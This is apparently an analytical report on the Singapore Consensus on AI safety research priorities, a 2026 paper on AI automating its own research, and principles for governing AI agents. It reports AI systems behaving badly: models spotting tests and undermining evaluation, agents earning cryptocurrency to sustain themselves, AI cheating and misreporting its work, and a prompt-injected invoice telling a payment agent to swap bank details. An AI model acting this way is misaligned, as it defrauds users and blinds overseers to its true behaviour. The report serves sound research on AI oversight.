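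| Training that makes models follow instructions | A better product | A model that follows an attacker's instructions more reliably |

Thresholds and verification are the most suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. Bucknall and colleagues similarly favoured verification and shared protocols, but they didn't claim their answer was definitive, and they studied the risks of cooperation without weighing them against the benefits. Incident records are also worth sharing if companies tell each other first and publish the details after everyone has fixed the fault.

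The Singapore Consensus addresses part of the problem by warning that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share, even where test results are not. The 2026 edition adds an exception for sensitive intellectual property. That helps a company protect its secrets from competitors but doesn't stop attackers from misusing research that has no commercial value.

This argument is also in tension with the introduction, where the Singapore Consensus recommends safety research because trustworthy AI will win people's confidence and encourage them to adopt it. If so, a company that knows how to make its AI more reliable has a market advantage, which it would give up by publishing the method. Safety research is therefore less likely to be an area of mutual interest the more commercially valuable it is.

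Companies may keep even harmless information to themselves. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million in lost business and save each of its ten competitors $1 million. The industry as a whole would gain $5 million, but the company would lose by reporting unless it could count on the others to report their own incidents. A law could require them all to report, or they could sign an agreement with penalties. The Singapore Consensus does not address which would work better, because it excludes policy research.

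## The 2026 Singapore Consensus and the September 2026 paper on automated AI research

Singapore hosted its second meeting on AI safety research on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 people from 13 countries. The revised consensus, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, came out in July. It keeps most of the earlier structure but has a more alarmed tone, and people from a wider range of organisations ran the process.

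### Who ran the second meeting

All eight members of the 2025 planning committee returned, and six new members brought the steering committee to 14. Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore was the only newcomer listed under a university. The other five were Lee Wan Sie of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, and Andrew Yao, listed under the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

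| Listed affiliation | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| University or university-linked institute | 8 | 8 |
| AI safety organisation (Future of Life Institute, Concordia AI) | 0 | 2 |
| Shanghai research laboratory | 0 | 2 |
| Industry association | 0 | 1 |
| Government agency | 0 | 1 |

The change is slightly smaller than it appears in the table, since Max Tegmark, now listed under the Future of Life Institute, is still a professor at MIT, and Yao is a professor at Tsinghua. The writing team changed more. Three of the five coordinators were academics in 2025, compared with two of the seven in 2026 (Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, both lead writers). The others in 2026 came from Concordia AI, the IMDA and the Future of Life Institute. Those three organisations also supplied the whole secretariat. Fewer than a quarter of the people named in the 2026 text had a university or university-linked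 institute as their first-listed employer, down from about a third in 2025.

Employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei also contributed this time, whereas the first meeting had nobody from a large Chinese AI company. Other contributors included six people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and an official from India's technology ministry. All of them contributed as individuals, as in 2025.

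The argument about areas of mutual interest is more useful with companies from both countries involved, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus adds some good candidates. One is a shared filter that removes instructions for biological weapons from training data. No developer gains commercially from keeping such instructions, so it would lose almost no advantage by giving the filter to a competitor. However, a tool that recognises dangerous text could also help someone find it. Another candidate is a chip with built-in mechanisms that can prove who is running what kind of computation without revealing the details. Two countries that had agreed to limit their training runs could use such chips to check on each other. Engineers still have to make these mechanisms efficient and get them into data centres.

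### Why resilience became a fourth area

The 2026 Singapore Consensus moved research on how society copes with AI failures from the control area to a fourth area, societal resilience. The stated reason was that a year of growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

Safeguards that don't depend on a model's developer are useful because the developer may no longer be able to prevent misuse. If someone downloads a model and uses it to design a dangerous virus, the developer can't take the model back, but a company that makes DNA to order can still refuse the order, whichever model the customer used. The 2026 text therefore recommends research on screening such orders worldwide. It also recommends tools that help defenders more than attackers, shared systems for reporting incidents, and ways for institutions to recover from disruption.

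As evidence of growing harm, the writers cite an estimate that realistic AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. A percentage that large usually means the first year's count was small, so it is better evidence of how fast the problem is growing than of how large it is. Unicef's figure is more informative about scale. In 11 countries, 1.2 million children reported that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

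Better monitoring could give earlier warning of other harms. In one cited study, researchers analysed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that discussion of emotional dependence on the chatbot rose sharply almost six months before major news outlets reported on the problem.

"Resilience" is a loose label for this area, because the area also includes topics such as watermarks, identity systems for AI agents, and outside awareness of what companies do with their unreleased models. That awareness would help people prevent a disaster at least as much as recover from one.

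### The new priorities

The first group of new priorities concerns misuse. People using new AI models had found over 1,000% more vulnerabilities in some critical software than before. This improves security if the software's owners find the flaws first and can fix them quickly. The 2026 Singapore Consensus therefore asks for research on deploying fixes faster and for harder tests of what models can attack.

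The risk in biology is harder to assess because the evidence is less direct. Several developers could no longer rule out a "high" risk that their models would help someone make biological weapons, and language models had surpassed experts with doctorates at troubleshooting virology experiments. The writers concluded that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years". Uplift studies are the obvious way to narrow that wide range, and the writers put them near the top of their list for biology.

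#### Models that anyone can download

The second group concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The 2026 Singapore Consensus puts them 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed models, depending on the capability. If that gap holds, a dangerous capability discovered in a closed model should appear in a downloadable model 3 to 12 months later. Defenders have only that long to prepare, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

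Removing harmful material before training seems to work better than suppressing the knowledge afterwards. In one experiment, researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as models with safeguards added later. The best methods for making a trained model "unlearn" something withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, which is little work for anyone equipped to retrain a model. Researchers don't yet know which capabilities filtering works for, and experiments are expensive because each one requires training a model from the beginning.

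The writers also say that open-weight models spread power more widely and make safety research easier. They don't recommend banning these models, and they note that keeping a model closed can concentrate power in its developer.

#### Systems that resist oversight

The third group is about systems that undermine the people supervising them. By then, models that recognise tests had become a practical obstacle to testing. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo decided the results weren't reliable evidence of good behaviour.

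Developers had also begun using AI to supervise other AI, including in safety tests, although nobody had verified that the supervising systems were trustworthy. The document calls for research on how to check them, but warns that this research can also increase the danger it is supposed to reduce, because a company that gets better at using AI to oversee AI may use the method to build systems that no person could monitor.

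The 2026 Singapore Consensus expresses more concern than before that people could lose control of AI altogether, though it judges that current capabilities are not enough for this to happen. It describes "credible fears" that some AI agents may soon spread across the internet like an invasive species, and points to agents that already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. In a passage on companies' internal use of AI, it asks researchers to assess how plausible an unmanageable "intelligence explosion" is, and how soon it might happen. Two months later, a group that included four people who had worked on the consensus published a paper that tried to answer these questions.

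### A policy note in a document that is not about policy

The 2026 Singapore Consensus has a four-page note near the front that groups the research by topics familiar to officials, such as child safety, mental health and open-weight models. Each of the seven entries explains what is at stake and lists the most urgent research. The note begins by repeating that the consensus is scientific and "not a policy document".

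That description fits most of the note. An official responsible for protecting children can use the entry to find the relevant research without reading 50 pages, and it contains no advice on what law to pass. But she would also learn that the science is fairly mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. More research will not do much about that, and the obvious remedies are standards and laws.

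Elsewhere, the 2026 Singapore Consensus takes positions on policy. In the conclusion, the writers ask policymakers to establish reporting requirements for leading developers and argue that treating AI as a race between great powers is bad for every country's population. These positions are reasonable, but a government that wants to win the race is unlikely to regard them as technical findings. The writers are also more specific than in 2025 about what they want besides technical solutions, though they still exclude AI policy research from the document's scope.

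### Incidents that existing methods could have prevented

The executive summary of the 2026 Singapore Consensus states that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. A later passage says only that "some" incidents "likely" were. The Singapore Consensus doesn't list the incidents or estimate the proportion, so readers can't tell which version is right.

Even the weaker version is awkward for a document that asks for more research. If a company released an image generator that undresses people in photographs, and its competitors already knew how to stop theirs from doing so, more research would not have helped, because the company needed a reason to use the safeguards its competitors used. The document acknowledges that market incentives were insufficient to prevent some incidents that researchers had predicted for years, and it questions whether scientific progress is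 "even the main bottleneck" to managing risk.

The writers still ask for more research, for two reasons. First, they say existing methods can't effectively safeguard open-weight models or guarantee a true result from a model that recognises the test. Second, companies' failure to use known methods is itself something to study. The writers ask researchers to find out how organisations come to skip safeguards, and how they could test a model properly when a release is only days away. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests missed that an update had made GPT-4o so agreeable that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour. Researchers had known for years that chatbots flatter users, so it is more useful to ask why nobody stopped the release.

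The consensus offers little help to a funder deciding how to divide a fixed budget between developing new methods and getting companies to use existing ones.

### Ten principles for managing AI agents

The companion report tries to close part of this gap between knowledge and practice. It covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions by themselves, such as editing files or sending payments. It focuses on agents because companies were deploying them quickly, and because doubts about their reliability and security were also holding back adoption. Its ten principles draw on developers' documentation, academic research, and guidance from governments and standards bodies.

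| Stage | Principle | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | An agent using access that its task doesn't require |
| Design and development | Traceable identity | Nobody knowing which agent acted, or on whose behalf |
| Design and development | Auditability | Nobody being able to reconstruct what an agent did |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Releasing an agent without knowing how it can fail |
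| Testing and deployment | Adversarial resilience | Attackers exploiting an agent, its tools or its suppliers |
| Testing and deployment | Multi-agent stability | Errors spreading and growing as agents interact |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | An agent drifting from its authorised behaviour unnoticed |
| Operation and monitoring | Interruptibility | Nobody being able to stop or reverse a harmful action |
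| Operation and monitoring | Legibility | Operators and users not understanding why an agent acted |
| Operation and monitoring | Human oversight | An agent taking irreversible actions that no person has reviewed |

#### Least privilege

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access it needs for its current task. For example, an agent that pays a company's suppliers needs to read invoices, match them to orders and prepare payments, but it doesn't need to change a supplier's bank details. The company can also require a person to approve any payment above $10,000.

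Suppose a criminal sends an invoice with hidden text instructing the agent to replace the supplier's account number with his own. This attack, called prompt injection, sometimes works on even the best models. If the agent can't edit bank details, the attack fails even if the agent tries to follow the instruction, so the company is protected without needing a smarter model. But the agent could still be tricked into paying a genuine supplier twice, because its job is to pay suppliers.

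Permissions also have to change as the task changes. An agent that has finished with the invoices and started writing a report should lose its access to the payment system.

Isolating agents provides further protection. In its work on coding agents, Anthropic argues that both file access and network access need limits. With open network access, a hijacked agent could send confidential files to an attacker, and with unrestricted file access, it could alter the system that blocks its network access. OpenAI's Codex agents have network access turned off by default and can edit only the folder they are working in. Users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, may have no such protection. Huawei's cloud division warned that OpenClaw could run with all of its user's permissions, so an attacker who took it over would control the computer.

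#### Traceable identity

The same company may find that its agent has paid $8,000 to the wrong supplier. If the agent logged in with an employee's password, the bank's records show only that the employee made the payment. If the agent passed part of the work to a second agent using the same password, the company can't easily tell which agent made the mistake.

Traceable identity gives each agent its own credentials, which show who authorised it, what it may do and when its authority expires. The bank can then see that an agent acted on the employee's behalf, and the company can cancel that agent's credentials without locking the employee out. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests cryptographically, so that a website can check that a request came from the agent.

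Agent identity offers weaker protection than least privilege because it mostly helps after something has gone wrong. It is also hard to manage when a system creates hundreds of agents that each exist for a few seconds, or when an agent keeps working after the person who authorised it has logged off.

#### Which principles rest on mature practice

The 2026 Singapore Consensus found the strongest agreement on the design stage. Least privilege is an old idea in computer security, and Singapore, China and the US standards institute have all issued guidance applying it to agents, though none has made it an enforceable rule for them. Google's and Alibaba's cloud businesses sell identity systems. Practice is much less mature for multi-agent systems and for the outside tools and components that agents depend on. Failures in multi-agent systems often appear only when agents interact, and testers struggle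 to reproduce them in a laboratory.

Maturity here mainly means that several organisations recommend or have adopted the same practice. This is useful to a company choosing a standard, but the companion report has little evidence on whether the practices reduce harm. Much of the report relies on developers' descriptions of their own products. It describes its findings as exploratory, which is fair.

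### The September paper on automated AI research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers the possibility that AI systems could soon do most of the work of building their successors. It defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The Centre for the Governance of AI's summary page dates the paper to 28 September 2026. That day, Bradley Olson reported on it for Axios in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026), and Stan reported on it for The Next Web in *The window for action may close* (2026). It is a working paper, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists it in a series from the centre and a Cambridge research group.

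Thirteen of the 22 authors have university affiliations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and seven had co-written the Science paper. One co-author had praised that earlier paper for having no industry participation. The September paper has three authors from leading companies: Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft. A fourth, the economist Anton Korinek, lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, the three company authors signed in a personal capacity.

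Horvitz chaired the 2008–09 panel, whose members were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion, and signed the 2015 letter, which did not address the subject. He has now co-written a paper arguing that heads of government should prepare for an intelligence explosion.

#### How much of the work AI already does

The September 2026 paper relies mainly on AI companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The paper also reports that these systems sometimes cheat, misreport their work or fail at debugging that an experienced researcher can do.

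The September 2026 paper predicts that AI will automate most AI research within a few years. It cites "tentative extrapolations" in which AI can complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. These are based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, which doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

The result depends heavily on which trend continues. Suppose that in September 2026 a system could do tasks that take a person 16 hours. A four-month project takes about 640 working hours, which is 40 times as long, or a little over five doublings. Systems would reach that length around January 2028 if task length doubled every three months, and around October 2029 if it doubled every seven. METR's usual measure counts a task length as reached when a system succeeds half the time, which would be a poor success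 rate for a researcher working alone on four-month projects.

#### The feedback loop

The argument for an explosion starts with the number of AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. A model generates roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of a human researcher's work, so OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, with a possible range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies currently employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

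These AI researchers would then improve the software that runs them, which would produce more or better AI researchers. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether the workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. With research fully automated, the authors' model is:

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β)

A is the quality of the software, and the left side is its growth rate. λ measures how much extra researchers speed up the work, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and c is a constant. If r = λ/β is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and if it is below 1, progress gradually slows.

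Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three branches of AI research. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

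If the two values are swapped, so that λ is 1.01 and β is 1.40, r is 0.72 and each doubling takes 31% longer than the last. The same nine doublings then take about twelve and a half years, and there is no explosion. The data don't rule this out. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of the three branches extend below 1, in one case to 0.38.

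The estimates may also be biased. They come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from bigger computers, which would make r too high. They also mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. The paper reports both problems but does not determine which is larger.

#### What could stop it

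AI researchers need computers to run their experiments, and this could prevent an explosion even if r is above 1. Nobody knows whether those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion.

Training time is another constraint. At ten times today's pace, software quality would double about every two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Automated researchers would have invented several generations of improvements before the first was ready to use. They might get round this by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training, or by finding ways to train models faster. The authors have no direct evidence on how much either would help.

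Some research tasks may also be hard to automate and delay the rest. On this problem, the September 2026 paper cites *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, an economic model that Korinek and Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the September paper, helped develop. In that model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Together these effects can outweigh the bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. But the model includes progress in hardware as well as software, so it is only indirect support for an explosion from software alone.

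#### How sure the authors are

The authors are confident that AI will take over most AI research, but much less confident about an intelligence explosion. They call the evidence "preliminary", "mixed" and "in some cases indirect", and acknowledge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level an explosion would require. They conclude that there is a coherent path to one, and that the stakes are high enough to justify preparing for it.

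The September 2026 paper gives no probability, saying only that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously". Someone who thought the chance was 10% could accept that wording. In May, Clark (2026), one of the co-authors, had put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more in *Automating AI Research*. As at Asilomar, people with very different views may have agreed to the same wording.

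The case for preparing for automated AI research doesn't depend on it being highly probable, because its dangers would arrive too quickly for an ordinary political response. In the September 2026 paper's example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into one person at a time. The paper also warns that people who stop doing AI research may lose the skill to supervise it, and that a company or state could turn a small lead over its rivals into a decisive one.

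#### The research and data they ask for

This is mainly a policy paper, and much of the research it calls for needs data that only companies have. To estimate r properly, researchers would need to know how companies divide their spending among human staff, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do research. To notice an explosion early, they would need regular figures on how much of the work AI does and how quickly its efficiency improves. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider both requiring companies to report such figures in a standard form and funding outsiders to measure them. They also call for research on verifying international agreements, and suggest prizes, tax incentives and allocations of computing power to direct more effort towards safety.

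In July, the 2026 Singapore Consensus recommended several of the same measurements as the September paper. Their agreement isn't independent, because both documents draw on an earlier paper on measuring automation that Alan Chan co-wrote, and Chan, Bengio, Mindermann and Dawn Song worked on both documents.

Other proposals go much further than anything in the Singapore text. Governments could limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, develop ways to pause particular research in data centres, and require some of it to be done on computers with no outside connection. The paper warns that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favours.

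The company scientists deserve credit for endorsing rules that would bind their own employers. But OpenAI and Anthropic already track some of these figures and publish them selectively. The companies could release the breakdown of their research spending now, without waiting for a law, and doing so would help settle the argument about r more than another paper would.

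## Who has used the Singapore Consensus, and whether it sets priorities

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* expresses the hope that it "can inform research funding". No publicly known grant or call for proposals names either edition, though a small one would be easy to miss. The second edition came out only in July 2026, but funders have had the first since May 2025.

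### Research funding

Some funders have paid for research on the same subjects. AI Singapore's *AI RESEARCH-GOVERNANCE* (2025), a call for proposals from the country's national AI programme, offered up to S$1.2 million per project and had "alignment and safety" among its themes. But AI Singapore announced the call on 15 April 2025, eleven days before the first Singapore meeting. One of its staff contributed to the Consensus and may have seen a draft by then, but the theme is so broad that AI Singapore could easily have chosen it without one.

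Singapore's government also has a much larger budget it could direct towards the Consensus's list. *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026), an announcement from the digital ministry (MDDI), covers public AI research from 2025 to 2030. The stated aims are stronger research and global competitiveness, and they don't commit any of the money to the Consensus.

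Outside Singapore, the funding call that most closely matches the Consensus is the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which offers up to $1 million per project for research on the safety of interacting AI systems. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, manages the call, and one of its employees contributed to the 2025 Consensus, which could plausibly have influenced the call that way. However, applicants could already attend information sessions on 30 June 2026, so the call came before the second edition, which gives multi-agent systems more attention.

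### Government institutes and joint tests

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea have tested AI agents together, and two people from the Korean institute contributed to each edition of the Consensus. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026), a page from the Singapore institute, describes how the two institutes gave agents 12 realistic tasks, in areas such as customer service, and checked whether the agents leaked sensitive data. Some agents completed a task but mishandled the data. For example, an agent might answer a customer correctly but include another customer's address.

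This test fits the 2026 writers' call for benchmarks that better predict reliability in real use. Singapore AISI lists the test alongside the Consensus but does not present it as a result of the Consensus.

The institute also ran a challenge in 2026 in which participants from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages. Its page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that protections were inadequate across languages. The challenge also resembles one of the priorities in the 2026 edition, which calls for safety benchmarks in many languages. But Singapore's interest in the problem probably doesn't come from the Consensus, because IMDA officials had already described an earlier regional challenge of the same kind in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, their post about the first edition.

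### Political statements, reports and companies

Political proposals match the research priorities most closely on incident reporting, one of five research directions that the 2026 writers consider relevant to every policy area. On 28 October 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for sharing lessons from serious AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) reported that a Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, had called for agreement on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting a month earlier. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the foreign minister asked for common rules and testing standards at the United Nations.

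Officials who worked on the Consensus may well have carried these ideas to their ministers. But the Science paper had asked in 2024 for incident reports, and laws in the EU and California already required them. Norway and Finland had also put shared incident reporting into a joint statement that Wong and more than 20 other leaders signed, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. All of this is the weakest grade of evidence, resemblance, and much of it comes from the government that hosted the meetings.

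The OECD published the IMDA post with a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own, so publishing it did not amount to endorsing the Consensus. An OECD official contributed to the first edition and a UN Development Programme official to the second, both as individuals. Neither the OECD nor the UN is known to have formally adopted either edition.

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus used the International AI Safety Report as a source, so the documented influence runs from the report to the Consensus.

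Company research is similarly hard to trace to the Consensus. The 2025 planners drew on the agendas of three leading companies, so later work by those companies would resemble the Consensus even if nobody there had read it. CNA reports that an OpenAI article on safety standards highlighted the Singapore institute, and that a minister called the mention "encouraging", but no leading company is known to have organised its research around the list.

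The clearest citation of the Consensus is in *Expert Survey*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) wanted a ranking of research directions, and they include the Consensus among several "high-quality" overviews of the field, none of which "attempt to explicitly rank research directions".

### Thirteen topics in no order

The 2025 edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, lists 13 numbered topics under three areas. A funder with a fixed budget has to decide what to leave out. Spreading $10 million evenly over all 13 topics would provide about $770,000 for each.

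The 2025 Singapore Consensus describes audit techniques and benchmarks as "central to risk assessments", and in the next topic it describes forecasting AI's effects on society as "one of the most central goals of risk assessments". Both descriptions are reasonable, but they give little help to a funder who can afford only one of the two.

The Singapore Consensus says it tried to include topics suggested by researchers in universities, companies and civil society. Such consultation tends to produce an unranked list, because few people object to an extra topic, but ranking one last could offend the people who work on it.

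The 2026 edition comes closer to setting priorities. It calls itself a "prioritised research agenda" and marks three priorities as critical: preventing and withstanding misuse, making open-weight models safer, and testing and controlling systems that resist oversight. Each responds to a change in the previous year, so funders can at least see what has become more urgent.

However, these three critical priorities are very broad, and together they draw on all four areas of the document. The priority on misuse alone covers the whole of the development, control and resilience areas, and the priority on systems that resist oversight adds evaluations, which belong to risk assessment.

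The note for policymakers has the same problem. Its seven policy areas contain about 35 research directions that "experts judge most urgent", and these refer to 12 of the 13 numbered topics in the 2026 edition. The only topic they don't cite is infrastructure and institutions for AI agents, though under another topic the note recommends ways to identify agents.

A funder could get a rough ranking of research topics by counting how many of the seven policy areas each one appears in. Monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem appears in six, evaluations of AI systems in five, and assessing the risk of losing control in only one. But this count measures how many problems a topic bears on, and a topic that matters for only one problem could still deserve the most money if that problem is the worst.

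### A survey that ranks research areas

O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers to score individual areas. They invited 515 people, most of whom had written relevant papers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who described themselves were academics, most of the others worked for companies or non-profits, and only one worked mainly for a government.

The survey divided the field into 105 areas in 20 categories. Respondents chose categories they knew and rated the areas in them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

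- Importance: Solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: An extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either statement, which left 76.

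| Rank | Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Score | Place in the 2025 Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | Risk assessment |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | Risk assessment |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 | Risk assessment |
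| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | Control |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 | Risk assessment |
| 74 | Why very large networks can learn well (double descent) | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 | No topic of its own |
| 75 | Built-in biases of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 | No topic of its own |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 | No topic of its own |

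The Singapore Consensus covers the survey's top five areas and has no separate topic for the bottom three, which concern the general theory of machine learning. This match is weak evidence of agreement, because a list as broad as the Consensus would include the top areas of almost any ranking, and because the survey and the Consensus share a source, a 2024 review by Usman Anwar and colleagues.

The lists match less well further down. The 2025 Consensus includes formal verification, which ranked 54th in the survey, based on 11 ratings. The 2026 writers want methods that make open-weight models reliably "unlearn" dangerous capabilities, as part of a critical priority. In the survey, an area that included unlearning ranked 67th, averaging 3 for both importance and tractability. Those averages rest on only four or five ratings, given before open-weight models came as close to the leading closed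 ones. Still, the result gives funders a reason to ask whether unlearning is the best way to make these models safer.

#### How far to trust the ranking

The exact positions mean very little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one more person had answered "neutral", the area would have dropped to joint fourth, or to joint 14th if that person had strongly disagreed.

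Results based on more ratings deserve more trust. Research on detecting hidden capabilities in models ranked sixth, based on ratings from sixteen people who agreed unusually closely. The preference for testing and monitoring over theory also appears in many areas, so it doesn't depend on three people's ratings. This preference could still reflect who answered, since people chose which categories to rate and may have favoured their own work.

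The ranking also depends on the formula. Access control, which limits who can reach a model and what they can do with it, came 44th overall. Respondents thought it very important (4.75) but doubted that $10 million would achieve much (2.75). Ranked by importance alone, it would have come joint third. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments fund such areas, since they can afford larger and longer programmes.

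Some areas are missing for reasons unrelated to their value. The 29 dropped areas include everything under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, because too few respondents rated them. They also include tests of how well AI can automate AI research, which the 2026 Singapore writers and the September paper treat as urgent. The survey left out research on social factors from the start, so a funder can't learn much from it about societal resilience.

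The funder Open Philanthropy (2025) also disagrees with the survey. It listed 21 research areas, with stars beside its favourites and daggers beside topics for which it set a high bar. It starred an area on jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards, but defending against jailbreaks came 51st in the survey. The two descriptions don't match exactly, and only four people rated the survey's version, but an applicant would get opposite advice from the two lists. Open Philanthropy could easily publish its preferences because it was spending its own money and didn't need a hundred people to agree.

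### Whether a shared map is enough

Defenders of the Singapore process can reply that an unranked list is useful in itself. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, the IMDA officials describe the Consensus as giving countries "a common language for international collaboration". The survey gives some support to the idea that unranked lists are useful, since ranking requires a set of options and O'Brien and colleagues built their categories from earlier unranked overviews of the field.

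Funders also have good reasons to rank the options differently, so a single global ranking might not suit them. Singapore needs safeguards that work in Southeast Asian languages, while a foundation with $10 million can't do much about the security of data centres.

The more important defence is that the process regularly brings together Chinese, American and other scientists. Tan made the political case for such meetings when he asked for communication channels that "remain open, even when competition is intense", as The Straits Times reported. Ranking research priorities could make the meetings harder to hold. Officials might not want to help put another government's favourite research at the bottom, and a company's employees might not want to rank work their employer sells.

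The original planners returned in 2026 and the range of Chinese participants widened, which is some evidence that the approach works. The IMDA officials also report an earlier case of practical cooperation, in which China took part in Singapore's regional testing challenge alongside India, Japan and South Korea. The Carnegie Endowment's finding about international forums and China also supports the approach, although it concerned other meetings.

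None of this shows that the contact has changed what anyone researches or prevented an accident. It would be much better evidence if contacts made in Singapore had led an American and a Chinese laboratory to run the same safety test and exchange results, or had led one to warn the other about a fault. No such case is publicly known, but participants might keep one quiet, so this is only weak evidence that the meetings have achieved little.

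The defence also assumes that the organisers must choose between contact and a ranking. Experts do disagree about priorities, including some that involve the planners' own work. In the survey, opinions varied most on building AI whose safety people can verify mathematically, an approach that Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark have championed. Its 12 ratings ranged from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. The Singapore Consensus can include such research without showing that experts are divided over it.

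In an anonymous questionnaire, participants could show where they disagree without having to defend a ranking in public. If only a third of the 113 people named in the 2025 edition had scored all 13 topics, each topic would have had about 38 ratings, more than twice as many as any area in the survey. The organisers could publish the spread of scores as well as the averages, and compare the answers of Chinese and American participants. A topic that both groups scored highly would be a good candidate for joint funding.

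## Whether the statements represent AI researchers

In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that they are encouraged by "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities". These experts had accepted an invitation to a meeting on AI safety, and some had already agreed on similar priorities in published work.

### The same names

Six planners of the first *Singapore Consensus* had also co-written the Science paper: Yoshua Bengio, Dawn Song, Stuart Russell, Lan Xue, Ya-Qin Zhang and Tegan Maharaj. Jeff Clune, who also co-wrote the paper, was a contributor in Singapore. Sören Mindermann helped to write the Science paper and both Singapore texts. When Andrew Yao joined the steering committee in 2026, half of its 14 members were co-authors of the Science paper. About 35 of the 113 people named in the 2025 edition also appear in the 2026 edition.

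All three documents call for better tests of dangerous capabilities, but their contributors overlap so much that this agreement is closer to one group repeating its view than to three groups reaching it separately. For a reader unconvinced by the Science paper, the Singapore texts add only a little support for the points they share with it.

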